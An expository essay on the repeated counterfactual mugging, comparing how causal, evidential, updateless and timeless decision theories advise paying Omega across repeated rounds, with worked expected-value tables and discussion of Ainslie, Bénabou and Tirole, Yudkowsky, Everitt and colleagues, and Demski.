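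Ainslie traces the conflict to hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to value a reward roughly in inverse proportion to its delay. Someone who discounts this way may prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are far off, then switch to the smaller, earlier one when it is close. Omega's player needn't discount this way to face a conflict. The player's selves may all care equally about the same money and still conflict, because each decides after seeing tails. Each wants the others to be willing to pay but would rather keep its own $100.

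Ainslie's account has a gap where the fresh-start objection applies. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) say Ainslie is "much more elusive" about why giving in today should make someone likelier to give in tomorrow. Their own answer is self-reputation. People don't know exactly how strong their will is and can't accurately recall the motives behind their past choices, so they judge themselves by what they did. A dieter who eats one dessert may conclude that the diet is hopeless and stop trying. Fear of reaching that conclusion helps the dieter refuse the dessert.

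In the mugging, this gives the later self a reason not to start afresh. After refusing once, you may decide that you are not the kind of person who pays Omega. You then expect to refuse in future, so paying now looks pointless. The refusal has changed your beliefs about yourself, but not the coin or the prizes. In the model, people show more restraint when the situation repeats and when they are more likely to be reminded of their lapses. Both conditions fit a player whom Omega keeps visiting.

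Bénabou and Tirole note that when circumstances vary, people look back and ask whether they gave in from weakness or because the occasion was special. In their model, people who find such excuses hard to check are more likely to become compulsive and to treat even trivial choices as tests of their willpower. A player who refuses to pay Omega once because the rent is due faces the same question about that refusal.

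Bénabou and Tirole cite only indirect evidence for this mechanism. They report that no study had focused directly on whether personal rules work because of self-reputation. The closest support they find is an experiment by Kirby and Guastello on a related effect, in which people resist temptation for fear that giving in now means giving in again.

An experiment by Quattrone and Tversky shows how easily people confuse a sign with a cause. Subjects held a hand in very cold water. Those who thought that tolerating the pain indicated a good heart condition kept the hand in longer, and those who thought it indicated a bad one took it out sooner, although neither choice could change their heart condition. Someone who pays Omega just to have evidence of being a payer may be making the same mistake. Self-reputation is different, because what you conclude about yourself can change what you do next,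 and CDT can take that effect into account.

Paying today can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to change your later choices. Suppose you assign probability c to today's answer settling all the later ones, so that you would always pay after paying and always refuse after refusing. Otherwise, today's answer has no effect on later rounds. Paying is then worthwhile if c is at least 0.22% at d = 0.9, or at least about 2% at d = 0.5. CDT therefore recommends refusing only if you are almost certain that the fresh-start objection is right.

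Self-reputation may well give an ideal follower of CDT no reason to pay. Bénabou and Tirole stress that their mechanism needs imperfect recall, since someone who remembered their motives exactly would not need to infer them from their actions. An agent that knows it follows CDT, and remembers refusing for that reason, learns nothing about itself from the refusal. Self-reputation can justify paying for a person who is unsure of their own character and remembers their motives imperfectly. It gives much weaker support to the claim that CDT itself recommends paying, because an agent learns less about itself from paying the better it already understands itself.

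### If you might be the simulation

So far, you have known that you are the real player. If Omega's simulation is detailed enough to have experiences like yours, you may not be able to tell. The simulated you also hears that the coin landed tails and has to decide whether to pay. If you are that simulation, agreeing to pay helps cause Omega to award the prize.

Take the one-off mugging, and suppose you have a credence s that you are the simulation whose answer decides whether the real person receives $10,000. Suppose also that you care about the real person's money as much as you would about your own. If you are real, paying costs $100. If you are the simulation, it earns the real person $10,000. CDT recommends paying when

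10,000s ≥ 100(1 − s)

which holds when s is at least 100/10,100, or about 1%.

Commenters on Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* raised the possibility that Omega simulates the choice. One tried to calculate the probability of being the simulation if Omega runs it only on heads, got 2, and suspected a mistake. The answer should be one half, because only the simulated you hears the request on heads, only the real you hears it on tails, and the two cases are equally likely. Paying is then worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss.

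If Omega runs the simulation however the coin lands, the value of paying depends on how you divide your credence among three possible positions: the simulation on heads, whose answer counts; the simulation on tails, whose answer changes nothing; and the real person on tails. If you give each a third, paying is worth $3,300. If you keep heads and tails at one half each and split the tails half evenly, it is worth $4,975. Cooper and colleagues describe both methods, which philosophers call thirding and halfing, for a Newcomb predictor that only sometimes runs a simulation. In the mugging, CDT recommends paying under either method.

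The same idea appeared earlier in discussions of Newcomb's problem. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005) argued that you could base your choice on any memory or passing thought, so anyone who can reliably predict your choice must be able to predict everything else about you, and has in effect made another copy of you. A commenter objected that the predictor only has to forecast which box you take, and that a small part of your brain might be enough for that.

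Neal developed the argument more fully in August 2026. Neal argues that you should take both boxes when the predictor relies on statistics about other people. But accuracy of around 99.99% seems to Neal to require simulating the person's thoughts in detail. If consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, as functionalists hold, this simulation would be conscious, and you could not tell whether you were the simulation or the person.

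If you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, taking only the closed box has a half chance of causing the real person to gain $1,000,000 and a half chance of costing them $1,000, so CDT favours it by an expected $499,500. This figure doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, because CDT counts only what your choice causes, not what it suggests about the choice of the other you.

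The argument requires you to care about the real person even if you are the simulation. Otherwise, your choice matters to you only if you are real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since your thoughts are almost identical to the real person's and you can never rule out being that person. In the mugging, at even odds, a simulation would need to value the real person's money at only 1% of its own for paying to break even.

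Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human being perfectly, because quantum physics rules out an exact copy and some people's decisions may depend on tiny details. But the mugging only requires Omega to be more than 50.5% accurate, which it could achieve with ordinary statistics. If Omega predicted you that way, you would have no reason to suspect that you were one of its simulations.

The mugging also presents a difficulty that Newcomb's problem does not. Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest and that the coin landed tails. If you are certain of this, you can rule out being a simulation that Omega runs after heads. The argument works only if Omega's statement about the coin is false when the simulated you hears it. A simulated player in Newcomb's problem is wrong only about whether the boxes have already been filled, and Neal concedes that even this uncertainty might break the standard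 rules. A defender of refusing can therefore reply that doubting that the coin landed tails changes the problem.

Cooper and colleagues prove that the approach extends to a wide range of problems, in which CDT can endorse the policy that looks best in advance if the agent has suitable beliefs about where it might be. CDT may also be able to endorse other policies. The proof requires the predictor's behaviour to vary smoothly with the agent's policy, and they show that in some problems where it jumps suddenly, no reasonable set of such beliefs lets CDT endorse the best policy.

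None of this depends on later rounds, because Neal's argument concerns a single Newcomb problem and the 1% threshold above comes from a single meeting with Omega. If you accept the argument in the three-round game, you pay in round three, when no rounds remain, and you pay in rounds one and two for the same reason. You would pay in the later rounds whatever you did in the current round, so paying now doesn't improve them.

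## Refusing now and committing to pay from the next round on

A simulating Omega rewards people who would pay in the current round, whatever they did before. Someone who refuses today and pays from the next round on can therefore win every later prize that a steady payer can, and also keeps today's $100. This is a serious problem for the argument from later rounds, which is meant to justify paying now. The later prizes only give someone a reason to be a payer by the next toss.

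### Three plans after tails

Suppose the coin has just landed tails and you know that exactly ten rounds will follow, each with a fresh coin. Omega simulates you again in every round. As before, each later round is worth $4,950 on average to a payer and nothing to a refuser.

| Plan | Today | Ten later rounds | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse now and always | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay now and always | −$100 | +$49,500 | +$49,400 |
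| Refuse now and bind yourself to pay from the next round on | $0 | +$49,500 | +$49,500 |

Of the first two plans, paying is better by a wide margin. But refusing now and committing to pay later beats paying throughout by exactly $100, however the later coins fall, because both plans lead to the same payments and prizes from the next round on.

Binding means fixing your later choice now, so that your later self no longer decides. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, takes the term from a 2004 paper by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, and describes the bound self as an automaton that carries out the plan without reconsidering it. According to Schwarz, it is uncontroversial that you should bind yourself to taking one box if you can do so before a Newcomb predictor makes its prediction. CDT recommends this too, just as it recommends committing to pay before Omega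 scans you. It also recommends binding yourself now to pay in the ten later rounds of the mugging, since Omega has not yet run those simulations, but not in today's round, where the coin has already ruled out the prize.

CDT can assess the refusal and the binding separately. Refusing saves $100 and, with this Omega, affects nothing else. Binding yourself brings in $49,500 on average. You can do both, so CDT recommends both. A LessWrong dialogue, *Why one-box?*, describes the same combination for Newcomb's problem. Its defender of two-boxing takes both boxes in the present problem, while agreeing that the best theory to follow is one that recommends taking one box in every problem where the prediction hasn't been made yet.

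The other speaker in the dialogue objects that one-boxers end up richer. People often say the same about those who pay Omega, and payers do end up richer than people who always refuse. But in the ten-round case, once today's coin has landed tails, someone who refuses now and commits to paying from the next round on ends up richest.

Nesov's contract with a third party can bind you without turning you into an automaton, if you sign it before the next toss and it makes you lose $1,000 whenever Omega asks in a later round and you refuse. You still decide when Omega asks, but a CDT player would now pay $100 to avoid losing $1,000. This works even in the last round, where a CDT player without a contract would refuse.

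The commitment works only if you cannot buy your way out of the contract. After a later tails, you would offer the third party $50 to tear it up, and they would accept, because otherwise you would pay Omega and they would get nothing. An Omega that foresaw this deal would predict that you will refuse to pay.

An agent who is bound in the strict sense takes one box without deciding to. Schwarz concludes that a rational agent might end up taking one box, even though an agent can't rationally decide to take one. In the mugging, CDT can likewise recommend binding yourself to pay without ever recommending a payment. The wiki's remark that CDT seems to prescribe paying doesn't account for this difference.

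### What Yudkowsky argued in July 2009

The older wiki entry, *Counterfactual Mugging*, credits Yudkowsky with the argument about the next round's $10,000 but gives no reference for it. Its reading list includes only one piece by Yudkowsky, the July 2009 LessWrong post *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, which the newer entry also mentions.

Yudkowsky's version of the mugging reverses heads and tails and uses larger sums. With the sides switched back to match Nesov's version, Omega asks for $1,000 on tails and gives $1,000,000 on heads if it predicted that you would pay. A policy of paying is worth $499,500 on average before the toss, and the prize is a thousand times the payment, compared with a hundred times in Nesov's version.

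Yudkowsky writes that "Yes" is the only reflectively consistent answer. An agent is reflectively consistent, roughly, if it doesn't want to change how it makes decisions. He argues that an agent who expects to meet many problems like this one "will self-modify to be the sort of agent who answers 'Yes'". But he says he has no general theory that gives this answer. His Timeless Decision Theory, then unpublished, dealt with Newcomb's problem and some similar cases but not with this one. By the time Omega asks, he would already know that he wasn't going to get the million. He wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had fallen, but could not say formally how to do this.

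In the post, Yudkowsky never suggests paying today to raise the chance of a prize in the next round, and the wiki's $10,000 is not his figure. He may have made the argument elsewhere, but the wiki doesn't say where. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a follow-up from August 2009, suggests that Nesov and Dai may have solved one of that theory's open problems with their updateless theory.

Yudkowsky's argument supports committing in advance more than it supports paying today. An agent that foresaw the mugging would have rewritten itself before the toss to pay when asked. An agent that first hears of the deal after the coin lands tails can also rewrite itself, but it can choose to start paying in the next round. With Yudkowsky's stakes and ten later rounds, an agent that does this expects $4,995,000, while one that also pays today expects $4,994,000.

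In Parfit's Hitchhiker, another problem in the post, such a delay is not possible. You are dying of thirst in the desert, and a selfish driver who can read faces offers to take you to town if you will pay $100 on arrival. Once you are in town, you will have no reason to pay. The driver sees this in your face and leaves you in the desert. Resolving to pay the next driver would not help, because your rescue depends on whether you would pay this one. In the mugging, once the coin has landed tails, nothing in the current round depends on your becoming a payer, so you lose nothing in that round by refusing now and committing to pay from the next.

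Some readers who commented on the post came closer to the wiki's argument than Yudkowsky did. One proposed counting $499,500 for each further offer you can expect and paying if the total exceeds $1,000. By that rule, about a one in 500 chance of a single further offer would be enough. Another compared the expected value of saying yes, with later rounds included, to an expected value of zero for saying no. That zero is correct only if refusing today means you would also refuse in every later round, so the calculation leaves out someone who refuses today and pays afterwards.

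### Others who recommended keeping the first payment

A LessWrong commenter recommended this in June 2009, a month before Yudkowsky's post. The commenter thought that the best plan before the toss is to commit to being trustworthy, but that once you know the coin fell tails, it is better to keep the $100 and make yourself trustworthy afterwards, provided you expect enough from similar encounters in future. The commenter was not Yudkowsky, since they later challenged Nesov to show that his and Yudkowsky's theories had any nontrivial application.

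Nesov replied that human beings can't modify themselves like that, and that his problem excluded further encounters. The second point doesn't apply to the repeated mugging, which adds those encounters, but the first still matters. Much later, a commenter under Yudkowsky's post thought that an AI should refuse the first request and rewrite itself to pay in all the following rounds. Human brains probably can't do this, so for a human it might make sense to pay even in the first round.

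Someone replied that this advice assumes you didn't expect such problems before Omega appeared but do expect them afterwards. The advice does assume this, and the assumption holds if we add more rounds to Nesov's story, because you learn of the deal only after the first toss. The reply also said that you should already be a person who would pay, just in case.

Schwarz gives a reason to doubt that last piece of advice, using a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon works out what you would do in Newcomb's problem and puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if you would two-box in that problem. A second, transparent box holds $1,000. Everyone should take both boxes in the demon's game. People who have bound themselves to taking one box in Newcomb's problem then leave with $1,000, and the others leave with $1,001,000. Unless you know which game you are more likely to meet, you can't tell whether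 binding yourself in advance will make you richer.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post had described a similar case for the mugging, in which a second being steals $1,000,000 from anyone who would have paid Omega. Paying is then a good policy only if Omega's offer is at least about twice as likely as the theft. One of Schwarz's readers objected that revengeful demons are rare, whereas people reward trustworthy characters all the time. That is a fair point about trustworthiness in ordinary life, but it is less clear how far it applies to paying strangers who describe coins they have already tossed.

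The ten-round case has none of this uncertainty. Once Omega has explained the rules, you know that ten more such offers are coming and that someone who pays does well in them. You therefore have a much stronger reason to commit to paying after the first request than you had before you heard of Omega, but by then you can no longer win today's prize.

### If you cannot bind yourself

Few people can reprogram themselves, and you may not find anyone willing to write the contract. If you can do neither, you can't carry out the plan worth $49,500. That doesn't necessarily mean you should fall back on the next best plan in the table, which is to pay.

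But if you can't bind yourself, you can't choose to pay now and always either, because your later selves will decide whether to pay if asked in the ten later rounds. Today you can only decide whether to hand over $100. If doing so won't affect their decisions, paying still just loses you $100, so being unable to bind yourself doesn't by itself give a CDT agent a reason to pay.

The advice changes if paying today would help you keep your resolve to pay later. Suppose that resolve will either hold through all ten later rounds or fail from the start. Paying is then worthwhile if it raises the chance that the resolve holds by at least about 0.2 percentage points, the same threshold as before for ten rounds. If that chance were 60% after refusing and 65% after paying, the $100 payment would add $2,475 to your expected winnings from the later rounds. CDT counts this gain in full because the payment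 causes it.

An effect of that size is plausible for a human. "I pay when Omega asks" is a simpler rule than "I pay when Omega asks, starting next time", and a person who has made one exception can make another in the same way. Bénabou and Tirole's work on excuses suggests why this might matter to someone who judges their own willpower by their past actions. Resentment at losing the $100 could still outweigh this effect, but the threshold is low enough that a person would need to be fairly sure of themselves to ignore the possibility that paying helps.

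Even then, you should first look for a cheaper way to strengthen the resolve. Suppose that a contract costing $20 would raise the chance from 60% to 65% by itself, and that paying Omega as well would raise it only to 65.1%. The extra 0.1 percentage points are worth $49.50, so you should sign the contract and keep the $100. In general, under CDT, today's payment counts only for what it adds once you have used every cheaper method that is worth its price, which is nothing for an AI that can reliably rewrite itself for free.

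### If Omega holds the refusal against you

Another reply is that Omega will take today's refusal as a sign that you would refuse tomorrow. If it does, your refusal lowers the chance of later prizes even though you really would pay. The plan of refusing now and binding yourself then looks much less attractive, as these expected totals for the same ten later rounds show:

| Plan | Omega simulates you | Omega goes by your most recent answer | Omega never forgives a refusal |
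|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse now and always | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay now and always | +$49,400 | +$49,400 | +$49,400 |
| Refuse now, bound to pay later | +$49,500 | about +$39,510 | −$500 |

If Omega goes by your most recent answer, refusing today costs you almost one prize on average. If Omega never forgives a refusal and you commit to paying from the next round on, you can expect to pay five more times and will never receive a prize. You would do better to refuse every time, and much better to pay today.

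This reply does restore a causal reason to pay today, and that reason can hold even if you are quite unsure how Omega works. Suppose you will be bound to pay in the later rounds whatever you do now, and you think Omega is probably a simulating predictor but might be an unforgiving record-keeper. If it is a record-keeper, refusing today costs you ten 50% chances of $10,000, or $50,000 on average. Paying is therefore worthwhile if the probability you give to a record-keeper exceeds the probability you give to an Omega that holds payments against you by more than 0.2 percentage points.

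One commenter under Yudkowsky's post thought you should pay only if Omega or someone else might use your choice as evidence about how you will act, and then make you a similar offer.

Refusing today often does affect what other people expect of you. Someone who watches you refuse can't see you later resolve to pay, and may reasonably expect you to refuse again. But if the rules guarantee that Omega simulates the bound version of you in every later round, today's refusal can't count against you. Anyone who argues that it still does is assuming a predictor that uses your track record at least some of the time, and CDT's reason to pay is again the ordinary one of protecting a reputation.

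### Starting next time, every time

The case for refusing now and paying from the next round on seems just as good when the next round comes. The fresh-start objection had the same problem, since each self can leave the paying to the next. So if only a firm intention binds you to the plan, you may refuse in every round and end up with nothing, even though you always meant to start paying in the next round.

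Real binding prevents this, because your later self can't repeat the argument. Under CDT, you also have no reason to delay binding yourself, even though you should delay paying. If you bind yourself before the next toss, Omega's next simulation will show you paying, and that round will be worth $4,950 in expectation. If you wait until after the toss, the round will be worth nothing. Someone who can sign the contract should therefore sign it now, with a clause that exempts today's request.

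The commitment also has to hold if the agent later wants to undo it. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post argued that an agent with an unlimited ability to modify itself could never guarantee that it would keep a new trait. Another replied that the agent could rewrite itself into a program that provably never removes the trait, most simply by giving up that ability. If the agent can still reverse the change after the next tails, it has only made a resolution, and Omega will predict whether the agent would keep it.

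The risk of endless delay therefore lowers the value of refusing now and intending to pay later, perhaps from $49,500 to nothing. It raises the value of paying today only if paying would make you less likely to put off later payments. After paying once, you can still save $100 at the next tails by deciding that one payment was enough, so you need something to hold you to later payments just as much if you start today as if you start tomorrow.

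## What evidential and updateless decision theory advise in the same rounds

In the one-off mugging, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing after tails. Their advice can differ when more rounds follow, because under EDT what today's payment reveals about you matters as well as what it causes. UDT can recommend the same payment without relying on the later rounds. Two players may therefore pay Omega $100 in the same round for different reasons, and a change in the rules can remove one player's reason without affecting the other's.

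### Paying as good news

EDT calculates expected utility given your act and everything you have observed. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives the example of a Newcomb problem in which both boxes are transparent. EDT recommends taking both boxes there, because you can already see what they hold and your choice tells you nothing more about it. Similarly, once you have seen tails in the mugging, paying tells you nothing more about today's prize. But you have not seen the later coins or Omega's later predictions, so your payment can still be evidence about those.

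Suppose that Omega simulates you and that exactly one more round is certain to follow. Let e be the probability that you would pay in that round if you pay today, minus the probability that you would pay in it if you refuse today. Being a payer in the later round is worth $4,950 on average, so for EDT the value of paying today is

−$100 + $4,950e

EDT counts the whole difference e and recommends paying when e is at least about 2.02 percentage points. CDT has the same threshold but counts only the part of the difference that today's payment causes.

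### Evidence without influence

Suppose half the people in your position are steady and half are tight-fisted, and you don't know which you are. Steady people pay 80% of the time when Omega asks, and tight-fisted people pay 20% of the time. The exceptions are due to passing moods. After today's round, Omega gives you a drug that erases your memory of what you did and any other effect your choice had on your character. Omega then explains the game again and tells you which round it is.

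If you pay today, the probability that you are steady rises from 50% to 80%. The probability that you would pay next time is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, compared with 32% if you refuse today. The difference of 36 points is worth $1,782, which leaves a net gain of $1,682 after today's payment, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing because the drug prevents today's payment from affecting the next round.

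People who pay today end up with $3,266 on average, compared with $1,584 for people who refuse, because more of those who pay are steady. Paying still leaves a person $100 poorer than refusing would have, whether they are steady or tight-fisted.

The advice can also differ the other way round. Suppose there is no drug, and paying today makes anyone five points more likely to pay next time. Impulsive people usually pay today but rarely pay later, while cautious people do the opposite:

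| | Chance of paying today | Chance of paying later after refusing today | Chance of paying later after paying today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | 80% | 10% | 15% |
| Cautious | 20% | 60% | 65% |

If you are equally likely to be either type, paying today is evidence that you are impulsive. The probability that you would pay later is 25% if you pay today and 50% if you refuse, so EDT recommends refusing. CDT recommends paying, because paying today causes a five-point increase in the probability that you pay later, which is worth $247.50.

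### When your choice tells you nothing new

EDT's reason to pay in the drug case disappears if you already know that you are steady. You would then have an 80% chance of paying next time whatever you did today, so paying would lose you $100 for no gain.

It also disappears if you are already certain whether you will pay later. Your choice today doesn't change that certainty, so e is zero. An agent that knows it will always follow EDT is in this position when there is a known last round. EDT recommends refusing after tails in that round, so the agent knows it will refuse then, and paying today can't be evidence that it will pay. The backward induction that leads CDT to refuse in all three rounds of the earlier example then works for EDT too.

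EDT can recommend paying even when you are almost certain that you won't. Suppose you are 99% sure that you never pay Omega and think there is a 1% chance that you always do. Paying today would prove that you always pay, so e is 100 points and EDT recommends paying.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies agents that make a series of choices in a world that contains information about them. It requires the agent's model of the world to give every available action a nonzero probability, because an agent can't work out what would follow from an action it considers impossible. Such an agent can't be certain that it will refuse in the last round, so EDT's advice in the earlier rounds may depend on what the agent would conclude from seeing itself do something it had thought very unlikely.

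Everitt and colleagues call the facts about an agent that the agent cannot see the hidden state. They prove that if the agent knows the hidden state, CDT agrees with the version of EDT that uses only the next action as evidence. In the drug case, the two theories agree once you learn that you are steady.

### Two ways to apply EDT to a series of choices

Everitt and colleagues find two natural ways to extend EDT to a series of choices. Under action-evidential decision theory, the agent predicts what it will observe next from its history and its next action. Under policy-evidential decision theory, it also uses its plan for all later actions. They sum up the two kinds of evidence as "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am". In both versions, the agent reasons backwards from a fixed end, so it never relies on a plan it would later abandon.

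An example with a parasite that makes people fond of cats illustrates the difference. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and might later meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent notes that it would not pet the kitten, takes this as evidence that it doesn't have the parasite, and doesn't pay the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't use that evidence until it meets a kitten, so it pays the doctor.

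CDT has only one natural extension to sequences of decisions. Everitt and colleagues prove that including later actions in the calculation does not change what a CDT agent expects to observe next, because the agent never treats its own actions as evidence.

Everitt and colleagues do not discuss the mugging, so the application here is worked in the text. Take two rounds, with the same steady and tight-fisted people and the same drug. The coin has landed tails in round one, and Omega reliably simulates your choice in round two. If the second coin lands heads, you have nothing to decide. These are the probabilities for round two before you take your plan into account:

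| Round two | If you pay today | If you refuse today |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and you would have paid on tails | 34% | 16% |
| Heads, and you would have refused on tails | 16% | 34% |
| Tails, and you pay | 34% | 16% |
| Tails, and you refuse | 16% | 34% |

Both versions of EDT plan to refuse if Omega asks in round two, because no round follows it.

The action-evidential agent plans to refuse in round two but leaves this plan out of its evidence. It expects a 34% chance of the $10,000 if it pays today and a 16% chance if it refuses. Paying is therefore worth $3,400 − $100 = $3,300, and refusing is worth $1,600. It pays today because paying suggests that it would also pay in round two.

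You might expect the policy-evidential agent to avoid this mistake. If it would refuse when asked, a reliable Omega will predict this and never give it the prize. On that reasoning, paying today gains nothing and the agent should refuse.

But the formal definition gives a different result. It excludes only the cases in which the agent acts against its plan. The agent has no decision to make on heads, so the only excluded case is the one in which the coin lands tails and the agent pays. If the agent pays today, this leaves 66% of the original probability, and the prize accounts for 34/66 of that, or about 52%. If the agent refuses today, the prize accounts for 16/84, or about 19%. Paying is worth about $5,050 and refusing about $1,900, so the policy-evidential agent pays as well.

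This is a strange reason to pay, because the agent has treated its plan to refuse on tails as evidence that the coin will land heads. Everitt and colleagues consider a similar worry, that an agent might make rain seem less likely by planning to do something improbable if it rains. They answer that most such plans fail because the agent would not carry them out once it rained. That answer doesn't apply here, since the agent would refuse after tails.

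A CDT agent gives itself a 50% chance of being someone who would pay in round two, whatever it does today. The prize is therefore worth the same to it whether it pays or refuses today, so it refuses and keeps its $100.

### Why UDT recommends paying even in the last round

UDT can recommend paying without any such inference about your character. In the program Dai wrote for the mugging, the agent's decision algorithm is a subroutine called S. The program runs S if the coin lands tails, and if it lands heads, it runs a routine that predicts what S would have returned on tails.

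After seeing tails, most agents would give heads a probability of zero. Dai's agent never makes this update. *Towards a New Decision Theory* explains that the agent can ignore a possible run of the program only if that run never calls S with the present input and does not depend logically on S's answer. Ignoring such runs can have the same effect as updating in ordinary situations, and Dai shows how it reproduces the usual probabilities for drawing coloured balls from an urn. But in the mugging, the prediction on heads depends on what S answers on tails, so the agent has to count the heads run at its original weight of one half.

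Omega's prediction must still depend somewhat on the answer. Dai requires only a "sufficiently large margin", which we can calculate from the payoffs. If answering "pay" raises the probability of a favourable prediction by m, the policy gains an expected 0.5 × $10,000 × m from heads and loses an expected 0.5 × $100 from tails. The gain exceeds the loss when m is above one percentage point.

Dai's program has only one round, but we can extend it to three by giving S a record of the earlier rounds along with the latest toss. S's answer after tails in round three then affects what Omega would have predicted if that toss had landed heads, so paying is worth $4,950 on average. The calculation is the same without the first two rounds, so UDT recommends paying a simulating Omega in the last round or the only round. The same reasoning applies when one toss governs every round.

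UDT therefore rejects the plan of refusing today and committing to pay from the next round on. After today's coin lands tails, with ten rounds to come, that plan is worth $100 more than paying throughout. But UDT also counts what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. Before the toss, paying in all eleven rounds is worth $54,450, while refusing only today is worth $49,500.

UDT can disagree with CDT even if they share a view of causation. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* finds that a version of CDT that ignored its observations would take only one box in the transparent Newcomb problem. The same change would make CDT recommend paying in the mugging if, like the one-box version, it evaluated your decision rule before Omega made its prediction.

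An obvious objection to paying after tails is that the payer gets nothing back. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes problems in which the benefit goes to the agent who decides from problems in which it goes to other possible selves. The one-off mugging is of the second kind. The payer no longer believes that the self who benefits exists, and paying has a higher expected value only under the probabilities the payer started with. Committing today to pay in later rounds is different, because you may still receive those prizes yourself.

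Whether UDT recommends paying depends on how Omega makes its predictions. If Omega predicts only from your track record, your answer in a known last round affects no prediction, so UDT recommends refusing in that round, as CDT does. In the earlier rounds, UDT recommends paying for the sake of the later prizes, so its case for paying this Omega does rely on later rounds.

### What Timeless Decision Theory recommends

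According to the LessWrong wiki, Timeless Decision Theory's answer to the one-off mugging seems undefined. Under this theory, you choose as if you were settling the output of the computation that makes your decision. Omega's prediction depends on the same computation, which is why you take one box in Newcomb's problem. But if you first update on having seen tails, you no longer count the prize for heads, so you have no reason to pay.

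Yudkowsky wrote in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that timeless decision theory (TDT), if set up correctly, would solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature, though he acknowledged that some problems remained open. In November 2010, a LessWrong user asked, *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* One reply called the theory underspecified and said that Nesov thought you could set it up by hand to pay, though others doubted this. Another reported a consensus that the mugging was a fairly good argument for preferring updateless decision theory.

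A commenter on the "alien abduction edition" of *Counterfactual Mugging* explained that you can make the theory agree with any UDT decision by drawing a suitable graph of what depends on what. The commenter added that the theory doesn't reach this answer naturally, because you have to put the extra dependence into the graph yourself. In 2015, Everitt and colleagues wrote that neither Timeless Decision Theory nor UDT had yet been explicitly formalised.

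Repeating the mugging may give you another reason to pay under Timeless Decision Theory. If you forget each round and every request looks the same, Omega will later simulate the same computation that answers today's request, so choosing to pay today also settles the later answers. This may explain the wiki's claim that Yudkowsky would pay if the mugging recurs, though the wiki doesn't say so. If it does, the wiki was wrong to add that CDT seems to agree, because CDT doesn't treat today's choice as settling the later ones. But if you remember the earlier rounds, the computation has a different input each time, so you could pay in one round and refuse in the next.

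### The three theories compared

In the table, each round has a fresh coin, you have just seen tails, and you are sure you are not one of Omega's simulations. The track-record predictor's later predictions depend enough on today's answer that paying the $100 earns it back in later rounds.

| Theory | Track-record predictor | Simulating predictor with a known last round | One-off mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
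| CDT | Pay, because this helps cause later prizes. Refuse in a known last round. | Refuse in the last round. Before it, pay only if this makes you sufficiently more likely to pay later. | Refuse |
| EDT | Pay, because this makes later prizes more likely. Refuse in a known last round. | Refuse in the last round. Before it, pay only if this is strong enough evidence that you would pay later. | Refuse |
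| UDT | Pay, because this policy wins later prizes. Refuse in a known last round. | Pay in every round, because each prediction depends on your policy for that round. | Pay |

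## One coin reused for every round, and agents that learn from experience

So far, every later round has had its own toss. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a repeated mugging with only one toss. The coin has landed tails, Omega explains the deal, and you pay $100. A week later Omega asks again and says it is still using last week's toss. In the third week you ask how long this will go on, and Omega says it will ask for $100 every week, forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated what you would do after tails and given you $10,000 in every week in which the simulated you paid.

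### No later round can bring a prize

Once you know these rules and have seen tails, you know that you will never receive $10,000, because the prize requires heads and the coin won't be tossed again. This is true however Omega predicts. Even a predictor that relies on your track record would use its record of your payment only after heads. Committing to pay from next week on was the best plan when each round had a new toss, but here it would only lose you more money.

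Under CDT, extra rounds make it worse to be a payer. If each week is followed by another with probability d, someone who always pays can expect to lose 100/(1 − d) dollars in total, which is $10,000 at d = 0.99. Someone who always refuses loses nothing. EDT also recommends refusing, because paying today is evidence that you will pay again, and here each further payment only adds to your loss. If one more week is certain and paying today raises the probability that you will pay then by e, EDT values today's payment at −$100 − $100e.

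The argument from later rounds therefore fails here, even though the game lasts forever. It can still work if you doubt what Omega told you about the coin. Suppose a track-record predictor will visit once more, and you think it will toss a new coin with probability u. Paying today is then worth 5,000u − 100 dollars, so you break even at u = 2%. In Demski's story you learn the rules in stages, so a CDT agent who at first expected new coins and a record-keeping Omega could sensibly pay in the first week and stop in the third.

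### Why UDT keeps paying

UDT still assigns heads a probability of one half, however many weeks have passed since the toss, so each week adds the same $4,950 to the expected value of always paying. Demski notes that, for UDT, choosing between paying forever and refusing forever has the same structure as a single mugging, and that paying in only some weeks falls in between. This assumes that every dollar is worth the same to you and that you discount later money enough to keep the totals finite.

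Over fifty years of weekly requests, you would lose $260,000 on tails or gain $26 million on heads. Demski expects many people to feel by the hundredth week that they are wasting money on a world that never existed. Several readers who replied to the post did not feel this way and were content to keep paying. One compared the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition.

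The comparison with a recurring payment seems right. Reusing the coin raises the stakes on a single toss, and you learn nothing new about that toss after the first week. Anyone who thinks the hundredth payment is a mistake needs a reason that does not apply equally to the first.

### Eventual Learning

Demski finds such a reason in how agents learn what problem they face. UDT relies on a prior, the probabilities an agent starts with before it learns anything. People who describe the mugging assume that the prior fits the story. A realistic agent has to start with a broad prior, which gives some probability to many strange worlds, and then find out which world it is in.

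UDT can prevent an agent from using what it learns. Suppose your prior gives equal probability to Earth and to Lizard World, where lizards reward people whose policy is to update on what they see. If you meet Omega once on Earth and the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, UDT recommends refusing to pay, even when you can see that you are on Earth, because your policy would have earned the reward in Lizard World.

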